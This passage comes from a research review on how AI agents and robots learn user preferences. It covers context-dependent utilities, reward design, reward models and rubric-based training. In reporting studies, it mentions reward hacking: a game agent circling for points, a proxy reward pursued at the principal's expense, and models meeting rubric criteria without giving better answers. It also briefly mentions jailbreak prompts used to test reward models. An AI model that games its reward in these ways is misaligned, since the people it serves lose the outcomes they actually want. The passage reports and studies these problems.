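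Suppose a hotel-booking agent thinks its principal is equally likely to want a quiet room with a late checkout or a lively hotel with an early start. If it stores these as two complete profiles, a question about noise also settles the checkout time. If it stores the preferences separately, it has to ask about both. But only the separate list allows for someone who wants a quiet room and an early start. An agent that relies on a few complete profiles may ask fewer questions but misunderstand an unusual principal.

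People may not yet have a preference when an agent asks for one. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a study in which an AI shopping agent asks about ten features of a sweater, from price to shoulder style. For each feature, people can give an answer that shows a settled preference or ask for help forming one. Depending on the help they ask for, the agent shows them example sweaters or a short technical explanation. This suits preferences that people construct when asked, though the agent's choice of examples could influence the preference it then records.

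People may also overestimate how much the agent has understood. *Is That Clear?* (2026) presents six scenarios, each with three smaller decisions, two of which the assistant asks about. A user who has just answered two sensible questions might assume that the assistant handled the third decision correctly too. Leaving one decision out lets researchers compare violations that occur next to a question with those that don't.

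An agent doesn't need to ask every question again for each new task. Xu and colleagues distinguish preferences about how an assistant communicates, which often stay the same across tasks, from preferences about particular subjects, which vary more with context. An agent could ask once how long its messages should be, and ask again about hotels when the purpose of a trip changes.

### Several parts of life in one plan

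A parent who has to travel for work during the school holidays has two sets of preferences that apply at once. Shah built SimBench, the set of 47 planning tasks described earlier, to test how agents handle such conflicts. Each synthetic user has two to five contexts, such as work, family and health. Each context has weighted priorities and a list of hard and soft constraints.

Shah's rule for conflicts starts by rejecting every plan that breaks a hard constraint from any context that applies. It then scores the remaining plans within each context:

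score = total weight of the priorities the plan satisfies − λ × number of soft constraints it breaks

The number λ sets the penalty for breaking a soft constraint. The rule keeps the plans that score best in the highest-ranked context, then uses each lower-ranked context in turn only to break remaining ties.

Suppose the parent ranks work above family and must land before a meeting on Monday morning.

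| Plan | Lands before the meeting | Work score | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on Sunday afternoon | Yes | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fly on Sunday night | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fly early on Monday | Yes | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Fly at noon on Monday | No | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The rule selects the Sunday night flight. Many parents would choose the early Monday flight, which would double the family score and hurt work only slightly, but the rule rejects it before using the family scores.

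A scalar utility function would make the same choice as the rule if it rejected the noon flight and gave the work score more than five times the weight of the family score. So the rule amounts to very uneven weights plus hard constraints. It depends on context because the situation determines which parts of the person's life count.

Shah gave the agents the ranking but not the formula, and asked them to use the ranking to resolve conflicts. The language model GPT-4o then scored each plan from 0 to 1 on how well it satisfied the user's constraints.

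| What the agent received | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.353 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Five similar past decisions | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Profile split by context, no conflict rule | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
| Unsplit profile, no conflict rule | 0.605 | 0.764 | 0.924 |
| Split profile with conflict rule | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| Split profile with rule and worked examples | 0.804 | 0.856 | 0.956 |

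Splitting the profile doesn't explain its advantage over past decisions. In a separate run on GPT-4o, an unsplit profile with the same conflict rule scored 0.788, against 0.793 for the split profile, a difference that chance could easily produce. On Claude, the unsplit profile scored slightly higher.

Shah concludes that the conflict rule provides most of the gain. This is well supported for split profiles, where removing the rule lowered the score on every model, but less so for unsplit profiles. In the separate run, adding the rule to an unsplit profile raised the score only from 0.765 to 0.788, which could be due to chance. Without the rule, split profiles did worse than unsplit ones on all three models, so the rule may partly be repairing a problem that splitting creates.

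The worked examples show how the user applied a constraint in the past. In one, a user who doesn't want to leave after 8 p.m. turned down a 9:30 p.m. flight that was $120 cheaper. The agent can learn the rule from this, and also something about how much the user would pay to keep to it. The examples raised the score by 0.094 on Llama, the weakest of the three models, but had no clear effect on the other two. Claude had a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks without them, so it had little room to improve.

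### Why SimBench and the lottery experiment disagree

Past choices worked better than written instructions in Ellis and Huang's experiment, but written profiles worked better than past decisions in SimBench. The main reason for the difference is probably where the written descriptions came from. Ellis and Huang's participants had to describe themselves, and their later choices were the test. SimBench's users are invented, so their profiles were complete and correct by definition. Shah generated the past decisions from those profiles, and the judge also checked each plan against the profiles. SimBench can show whether an agent uses a good profile properly, but not whether a real person could write one.

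The agent that relied on past decisions also had less information. Shah generated between 60 and 150 decisions for each user, but the agent saw only the five that most resembled the task, without labels for the part of life each came from. A real agent with access to its principal's calendar could often supply those labels.

The scoring has weaknesses too. When another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 560 of the same plans, its scores differed from GPT-4o's by 0.243 on average, which is more than the advantage over past decisions. Agreement on whether a plan met a particular constraint was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.345 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). But the two judges ranked the six conditions in the same order, which supports the comparisons between conditions more than it supports the scores themselves.

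Shah also found that 20 of the 47 task descriptions ended with a note on how an agent that ignored context would fail, and several notes named the relevant constraint. Every agent saw these notes, but they helped some agents more than others. With GPT-4o, removing the notes lowered the score on those tasks by 0.056 for agents with split profiles and the rule, and by 0.015 for agents without a profile. Removing them also cut the benefit of the worked examples from 0.111 to 0.051. Shah removed the notes from a later version.

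### How far a shopping agent shifts

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested how agents shop for a person who has said very little about what they want. They showed 17 language models two similar products in separate browser tabs and asked them to put the better one in the cart. Across 50 pairs of products, they varied the order and added labels such as "This product is a best seller!". Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same pairs.

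The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing a product with each feature.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Persuasive label | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | −2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 89 |

Some of these shifts are reasonable. An agent that knows nothing else about its principal has good reason to prefer a higher rating or a lower price, and one of the labels, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", describes a real benefit. But the order of the tabs is irrelevant, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose almost entirely by order. When Cherep and colleagues made the ratings and prices equal, most of the models favoured one position, usually the product they saw second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was then 47 points less likely to choose the product it saw first.

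The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference. The human figures are averages across 30 shoppers with different tastes. If half strongly preferred cheaper products and half strongly preferred expensive ones, the average effect of price would be zero even though every shopper cared about it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models a one-sentence description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The agents followed the preference it mentioned and largely ignored everything else. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, they nearly always chose the product with the expert's label, but the labels had almost no effect when they were told that the user didn't trust experts.

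People rarely mean such sentences so absolutely. A shopper on a tight budget may be happy to pay 50 cents more for a kettle that lasts twice as long. In another test, without user descriptions, doubling a product's price had only a modest effect on the agents' choices. Cherep and colleagues conclude that small differences are enough to trigger a nearly all-or-nothing response. An agent that responds to which product is cheaper, but hardly at all to how much cheaper it is, can't make the trade-off the shopper has in mind.

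An explicit score would avoid both problems. If a designer scores products only on price and rating, the order of the tabs can't affect the result, and a saving of $20 counts for more than a saving of 50 cents. The designer still has to find out how much this shopper would pay for a better rating, because the sentence about a tight budget doesn't specify that. The agent could use a language model to ask the shopper, then apply the formula.

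### Testing with real and invented users

With an invented user, a researcher knows the right answer in advance and can change one detail and keep everything else the same. This lets the researcher show that a conflict rule or a label on a web page caused a change in the agent's behaviour. Invented users also cost little, so Cherep and colleagues could run more than 80,000 trials. But the answer is right only because someone wrote it down, and a real person may want something their profile doesn't mention.

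Real people can reject a result that follows their instructions perfectly. They also contradict themselves and misjudge which agent understands them. Because they get tired, experiments with them are short and usually cover one type of decision. Ellis and Huang's experiment took 27 minutes on average and involved only lotteries.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests how closely simulated customers behave like human ones. It replaces the simulated customers in a test of airline and retail agents with people, while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. These people can judge how well the agent handled a request, but they have no stake in the result because they are following a script, such as one for booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.

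To compare a single utility function with context-specific judgement directly, researchers would need to follow the same people through different parts of their lives. Ellis and Huang studied people's real preferences in only one context, and although SimBench covered several, its users had only the preferences Shah wrote for them. Researchers could, for example, fit one set of weights to all of a traveller's bookings, fit separate weights to work trips and holidays, and give a language model the same records. They could then test which of the three best predicts the next booking, and which makes the booking the traveller is happiest with afterwards.

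## Experiments on reward functions for robots

Robotics researchers have compared a single rule with separate input for each setting more directly, by asking people to write reward functions. A robot's reward function is often a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as the distance to the nearest person or the number of squares of grass crossed. The robot plans the route with the highest total. Designers usually adjust the weights by trial and error until the robot behaves well in a few test settings.

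Good behaviour in those settings doesn't show that the weights will work elsewhere. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching its target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives into it. A booking agent could have the same problem if its principal set the weights while planning domestic trips, because the principal would have had no reason to think about transit visas.

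### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in that setting. The probability that w is the true set of weights is then

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

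Here w̃ is the weights the designer wrote, M is the setting they were written for, and φ̃ is the expected total of each feature the robot would collect there by following w̃. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate w becomes more probable if following the written reward would score higher under w than following the alternatives would.

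Suppose the test map has a dirt route of four squares and a grass shortcut of two. The designer's reward sends the robot along the dirt, and the only other reward she could have written would have sent it across the grass. The robot initially treats three candidate rewards as equally likely, and β is 1.

| Candidate true reward, per square | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability after seeing the written reward |
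|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −1, grass −3, lava 0 | −4 | −6 | 47% |
| Dirt −1, grass −3, lava −20 | −4 | −6 | 47% |
| Dirt −1, grass −1, lava 0 | −4 | −2 | 6% |

The written reward is good evidence that the designer dislikes grass, but it is no evidence about lava, because the test map had none. If a new map offers a route across two squares of lava or a detour across five squares of dirt, a robot that literally interprets a written lava weight of 0 crosses the lava. A robot that considers the worst plausible candidate reward compares −40 for the lava with −5 for the dirt and takes the detour.

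Averaging over the candidates would also favour the detour here, but not in every case. If the robot assigned equal probability to an unfamiliar surface being worth +20 or −20 a square, the average would be zero and it would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case. In simulations, it reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. It did less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into a familiar type, because this made it harder to find weights on the raw sensor readings that explained the behaviour the reward produced.

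But such a robot also avoids good surprises, like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that solving this problem would depend on asking the designer. Their experiments used simulated designers, so they didn't show whether real people's mistakes fit the formula.

### One reward for all settings or one for each

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a related idea on people. In one study, 30 participants used sliders to set the weights for a robot crossing five maps with different terrain. In another, 60 participants set four weights for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone tried two methods. In joint design, they looked for one set of weights that worked in all the settings. In separate design, they chose weights for each setting on its own, and the computer combined them by multiplying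 the evidence:

P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) · … · P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ)

Here θ is a candidate for the true weights, and θ̃ᵢ is the set of weights the participant wrote for setting Mᵢ. The robot then planned with the average of the resulting distribution.

This differs from averaging the weights that people wrote. For example, a designer is setting w, the value of an hour, for the earlier flights A and B, where A costs $120 more and saves 7 hours. A is the right choice, so any w above about $17 works, and the designer writes $100. On another route, the faster flight costs $90 more and saves 3 hours, but the cheaper one is right. Any w below $30 works there, and the designer writes $10. With the average, $55, the agent would book the wrong flight on the second route. The inference uses each number only as evidence about which flight is right, so it favours values between about $17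 and $30.

Separate design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design and produced 69.8% less regret in new settings. Regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible route. Participants also found separate design much easier, rating it 5.49 on average for speed and ease of use in the map study, against 2.35 for joint design.

The inference could have caused the advantage of separate design, so Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the jointly designed weights. This reduced the regret from joint design, but separate design still did significantly better.

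The advantage was largest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types per map, the trade-off was easy with either method, and with all five, each map was about as hard as the whole problem. The saving in time was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Across a wider range of problems, separate design took 25.7% less time and produced 43.6% less regret.

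These results support collecting a person's input one situation at a time, but they don't show that the person's aims differ between situations. The method assumes a single true reward and produces a scalar reward function. Ratner and colleagues also generated a target path from a hidden reward, showed it to participants and asked them to reproduce it, so participants were working toward a single right answer rather than their own wishes.

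The method would fail for the earlier traveller, who values an hour at $40 on work trips and $10 on holiday. Without a feature for the trip's purpose, it would treat the right choice on one kind of trip as a mistake.

### What happens when a reward leaves something out

A feature missing from the reward function can do more harm as the agent gets better at maximising its reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

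Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is then 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, which it is rewarded for, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The reward has then risen from 2 to about 14.1, while the true total has fallen to about 14.1, below the 16 it started at.

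The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor, the loss can grow without limit, whatever incomplete reward the designer chooses. For example, a shopping agent gets a $1 discount for each piece of personal data it gives a shop. Its principal values x dollars of savings at 10√x points, so each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The principal also loses one point of privacy for each piece of data. The agent's reward counts only the savings.

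| Pieces of data given away | Savings | Value of savings | Loss of privacy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | $100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | $400 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| 900 | $900 | 300 | 900 | −600 |

The principal would like the agent to stop at 25 pieces, but every further sale increases its reward.

The theorem has two main conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be impossible or bad for the principal, which is why the diminishing value of savings matters. The omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough to cancel the gains. This second condition would fail if the principal had only 60 pieces of data to give away, because the agent would disclose them all and still leave the principal about 17 points better off.

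If the reward includes privacy but treats every dollar as equally valuable, the agent will disclose either nothing or everything it can, unless a dollar is worth exactly as much as a piece of data. The designer therefore needs both the right features and the right functional form for the trade-off between them.

These are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the well-known example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race.

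Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could avoid changing anything the reward doesn't cover, but this is hard when nobody has listed those things. Or the person could regularly update the reward to cover whatever matters most to them at the time. They prove that these updates bring improvement as long as the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between them. Although the person's utility function stays fixed, the best incomplete reward to give the agent changes with the situation.

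Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a fixed reward would need to specify to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent. In their simplest model, a share q of outcomes is safe, each outcome is attainable with probability p, and the designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome with a probability of at least v. The reward must then contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

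(1/p) · [ v log₂(v/q) + (1−v) log₂((1−v)/(1−q)) ]

If 1% of outcomes are safe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and v is one half, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. That is manageable, but Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases would require far more, since describing one outcome in full might take terabytes.

The difficulty is probably smaller for everyday agents than in their model, where learning about one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the rest. Someone who refuses to give one shop their home address would probably refuse many others, so one answer can cover many cases.

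Marklund and colleagues also prove that a reward with very little information can still be useful if the designer limits how hard the agent pursues it. The shopping agent would do well with a cap of 25 disclosures. But the designer has to get the cap roughly right, which requires some knowledge of what the principal values.

### Features that matter more in some situations

Newer methods change the reward's features to suit the situation. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, consider a robot arm working near a stove. The arm's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot, although the person wants the same balance of safety and efficiency either way. The robot therefore learns a "calibrated" version of each feature, such as distance adjusted for the stove's heat, and gives these versions fixed weights.

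To teach a robot a single feature, such as distance from the stove, a person compares two situations and picks the one in which the robot better respects that feature, or answers that the two are equal. The person later says which situations they prefer overall, and these answers determine how much weight each feature gets.

In simulations, this method and those it was compared with were first trained on 100 or 300 questions. After that, it needed a tenth as many questions as methods that learned the effects of context indirectly, and with only 5 to 10 it was up to 15% more accurate. Because of the initial training, teaching the robot from scratch would take much longer than those figures suggest. The advantage also shrank when context affected all three features instead of one.

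This is a form of context-conditional utility. An agent could give a travel hour a basic weight of $10 and multiply the hours by four on work trips, which has the same effect as using separate values of $10 and $40. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method lets the agent reuse what it has learned about context when the weights change. If a pay rise increases the traveller's basic weight to $15, the agent can keep the multiplier and value a work hour at $60. That value would be wrong if the pay rise had changed only how much the traveller values holiday hours.

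### Language models that choose the features

A demonstration rarely shows which features of the scene matter. If someone guides a robot arm around a laptop and towards a person, they might want the robot to avoid the laptop, stay near the person or both. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) used a language model to identify the relevant parts of the scene from the accompanying instruction, then penalised the reward function during training for responding to anything else.

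This method needed up to 4.7 times less data than an earlier one that used the instruction only as an extra input. On a real robot, it reduced regret by 44.8% with the language model's marks and by 59.4% with perfect marks. Deleting the unmarked features worked poorly because the language model sometimes failed to mark an important one. The language model used the demonstration to interpret vague instructions, such as "stay away", and was right 76.4% of the time.

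*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward unchanged and reinterprets unfamiliar objects. If a person has shown a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, a language model infers that they want art supplies. The robot then treats modelling clay like the paintbrush, but not a toothbrush, even though "toothbrush" and "paintbrush" are similar words. In simulations with more than 50 new objects, *GIFT* predicted which behaviour the person would prefer 20% better than the next best method on two complex tasks and 7% better on two simpler ones.

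In inverse reward design, the robot does nearly the opposite and avoids what it doesn't recognise. Using common sense lets a robot benefit from the pot of gold, but only if the language model infers the person's intent correctly. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet measure its confidence or hold back when that confidence is low. An agent that spends money would need some of the caution of inverse reward design.

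*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that revises the list of features whenever a person corrects the robot. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the laptop as a feature, extend it to all electronics and remove a feature for an irrelevant bowl. The robot then relearns the weights from demonstrations. The table shows its results in simple navigation tasks, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best possible behaviour).

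| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a full list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Language model rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

FLEX also kept performing well through sequences of five corrections in changing scenes, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features built up. This fits Ratner and colleagues' finding that people can teach one reward through input about separate settings. However, none of the four newer experiments repeated Ratner and colleagues' direct comparison with joint design, and all four come from the same MIT laboratory.

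Language models now also write some reward functions. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model writes a reward function for a control task, and a system is trained on it. The model then uses the system's performance and a record of earlier attempts to write the next version. This saves designers a lot of tuning, but someone still has to decide what counts as good performance.

It is less clear how well these methods capture one person's unusual wishes. The 12 people who tested FLEX were teaching preferences that the researchers had chosen, much like Ratner and colleagues' participants. The paper on FLEX warns that a language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also ignores information about weights, so it takes "stay even further away from the laptop" to mean only that the laptop matters.

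Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let 12 people teach their own preferences, including how far a robot should keep a utensil from a person depending on how sharp the utensil is. Six of them wanted broadly the same thing, but a robot that assumed this pattern for everyone would have been wrong for the other six, who wanted five different variations.

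## Reward models and written criteria in language model training

Developers of language models usually train a reward model on human judgements rather than write a reward function by hand. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict their choices. The reward model can then score any answer, and the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

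### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a beats b | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are two answers to it, and r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the winning answer. The penalty is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%.

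A reward model gives each response a single score that depends on the prompt. A three-sentence answer can score highly after "I'm about to board, just give me the gist" and badly after "explain this in full". A reward model is therefore a form of context-conditional utility, with the prompt as the context. It misses context only when something that affects people's choices is absent from the prompt.

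### What pooled comparisons hide

Suppose someone asks an assistant the same kind of question every day and can get a short answer (A), a medium one (B) or a long one (C). On 60% of days they are in a hurry and prefer A to B and B to C. On the other 40% they are studying the subject and prefer B to C and C to A. The prompt doesn't indicate which case applies, so the reward model learns from the pooled comparisons.

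| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (medium) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (long) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first because B has the highest average, although B is the best answer on only 40% of occasions. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. An assistant that always gave the short answer would be right on 60% of occasions, and one able to identify which kind of day it was could be right on all of them.

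Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result that when there is "hidden context", Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average share of wins against the alternatives. This ranking is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Hidden context is anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is judging, what day it is or which instructions the judge received. The proof covers an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains.

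Putting B first can be right if the assistant has to give the same answer every day. The best choice then depends on how much each answer is worth, which the comparisons don't record. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 0 on hurried days, and 0, 10 and 5 on study days. B is then worth 9.4 on average and A only 6. But if they are worth 10, 2 and 0 on hurried days, and 8, 10 and 9 on study days, A is worth 9.2 and B only 5.2. Both sets of values produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, however much of it there is. They also show that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility.

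They tested for this problem on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then used the models to score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into helping with something dangerous. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the dangerous answer higher in 52% of pairs, and the model trained only on harmlessness did so in 4%. The combined model, trained without information about which instructions the raters had followed, did so in 25%.

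Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where raters seemed to be applying different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13%, and the model was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness. A wide range could be a signal for an agent to ask its principal a question, but the agent would still have to work out what information is missing.

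### Giving the reward model the context

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues proposed a system that first works out the context and then judges the answers within it. They proved that the total error is at most the error in judging within the true context plus the error from getting the context wrong.

In the flight example from the start of the report, flight B is better than flight A by $50 on a holiday. Suppose the agent estimates that B is better by $40 on holidays and that A is better by $150 on work trips. If it mistakes a holiday for a work trip, its estimate is wrong by $200. Only $10 of that comes from misjudging holidays, and the other $190 comes from mistaking the type of trip. Asking the person what the trip is for would therefore help this agent, while more comparisons of holiday flights would hardly help.

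The approach depends on whether models use the context they are given. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs, in which the better of two answers under one context was the worse under another. A model that ignored the context would therefore do no better than chance. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, with one context calling for nutritional and historical facts and the other for the effect on the food industry. Existing models did better with the context than without it but sometimes failed to take it fully into account. A small model trained on these examples did better than GPT-4 and the much larger Llama 3 70B. Pitis and colleagues also found that 16 to 32 of a user's choices were enough to infer a useful profile, though they had designed the examples to be easy to judge once the context was known.

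More recent work shows that a reward model can use context without following the preferences it contains. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied personalised reward models that read a user's past comparisons before scoring a new answer. They swapped the labels on these comparisons, so that the user's chosen answers appeared as rejected ones and the rejected answers as chosen. The new labels described someone with the opposite tastes, but the models kept about 86% of their originally correct predictions.

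The models did use the history, since including it raised accuracy during training from 48% to 97% on one dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics a user had asked about. Some answers are better for almost everyone, so even an ideal model might keep some of its predictions after the swap, but 86% seems far too many. Their remedy uses each past comparison to adjust a small set of the model's internal weights, pushing the chosen and rejected answers in opposite directions. It was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods. An agent's designer could run the same test by reversing a principal's recorded choices and checking whether the agent's bookings change.

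### Asking the same question more than once

A platform that can't observe the context of a comparison can still learn more by repeating the comparison in the same context. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats the platform needs to rank options by average utility.

Suppose an answer with sources is 1 point better than one without on one occasion in five, and 0.2 points worse on the other four. On average, it is 0.04 points better. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with score differences multiplied by five, the answer with sources wins 99% of the time on the first kind of occasion and 27% on the second. It therefore wins only 41% of all comparisons and ranks below the answer without sources. The platform could repeat comparisons on the same occasion to measure the two rates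 separately, then convert them back into +1 and −0.2 before averaging.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. Making the gap ten times smaller adds a roughly constant number of repeats. One of their methods varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a few on average. Existing data usually has even fewer. In January 2024, the comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

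The proof assumes that each repeat is independent, which is doubtful for a person who sees the same two answers five times in a row and remembers their choice. Using the method also requires knowing how noisy people's choices are. The method produces the best single ranking for all occasions, so the assistant with the short, medium and long answers would still have to give the same one every day.

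### Written criteria for each prompt

Another way to bring in context is to write a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a language model on about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each question, another language model scored them against the criteria, and training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

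In the simplest version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table uses Gunjal and colleagues' criteria and weights to score two invented answers.

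| Criterion | Weight | Full working, no safe dose | Safe dose, little working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains the partial correction | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
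| Reward | | 81% | 49% |

The criteria are specific to the question, but the verdicts are still combined into one number. The answer without a safe dose gets the higher reward because it makes up the lost points on other criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. The table shows how models trained in different ways scored on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by physicians.

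| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no other information | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Overall rating with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Overall rating with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but a reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, which isn't scored with rubrics, the relative gain over the plain overall rating was at most 7%, compared with 31% on the full HealthBench.

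A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. For these tasks, finding the right criteria mattered much more than deciding how much weight to give each one. In a separate test, models scored 37.2% when trained with the importance labels and 38.8% when trained without them. This fits Dawes's finding that equal weights often do as well as carefully chosen ones.

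Researchers have since looked for better ways to combine the verdicts. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), Yazdani, Souri and colleagues note that quite different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. They use a statistical model from exam marking to estimate an answer's quality from the whole pattern, and this raised scores by an average of 1.7 points across four sets of tests. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), Lan, Xiong and colleagues train on one class of criteria at a time instead of using a fixed weighting. Their method did better than weighted sums on HealthBench for models of four sizes.

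### Higher scores and worse answers

A model can learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers, which is another case of Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes: a judge that applies the rubric badly and a rubric that leaves something out.

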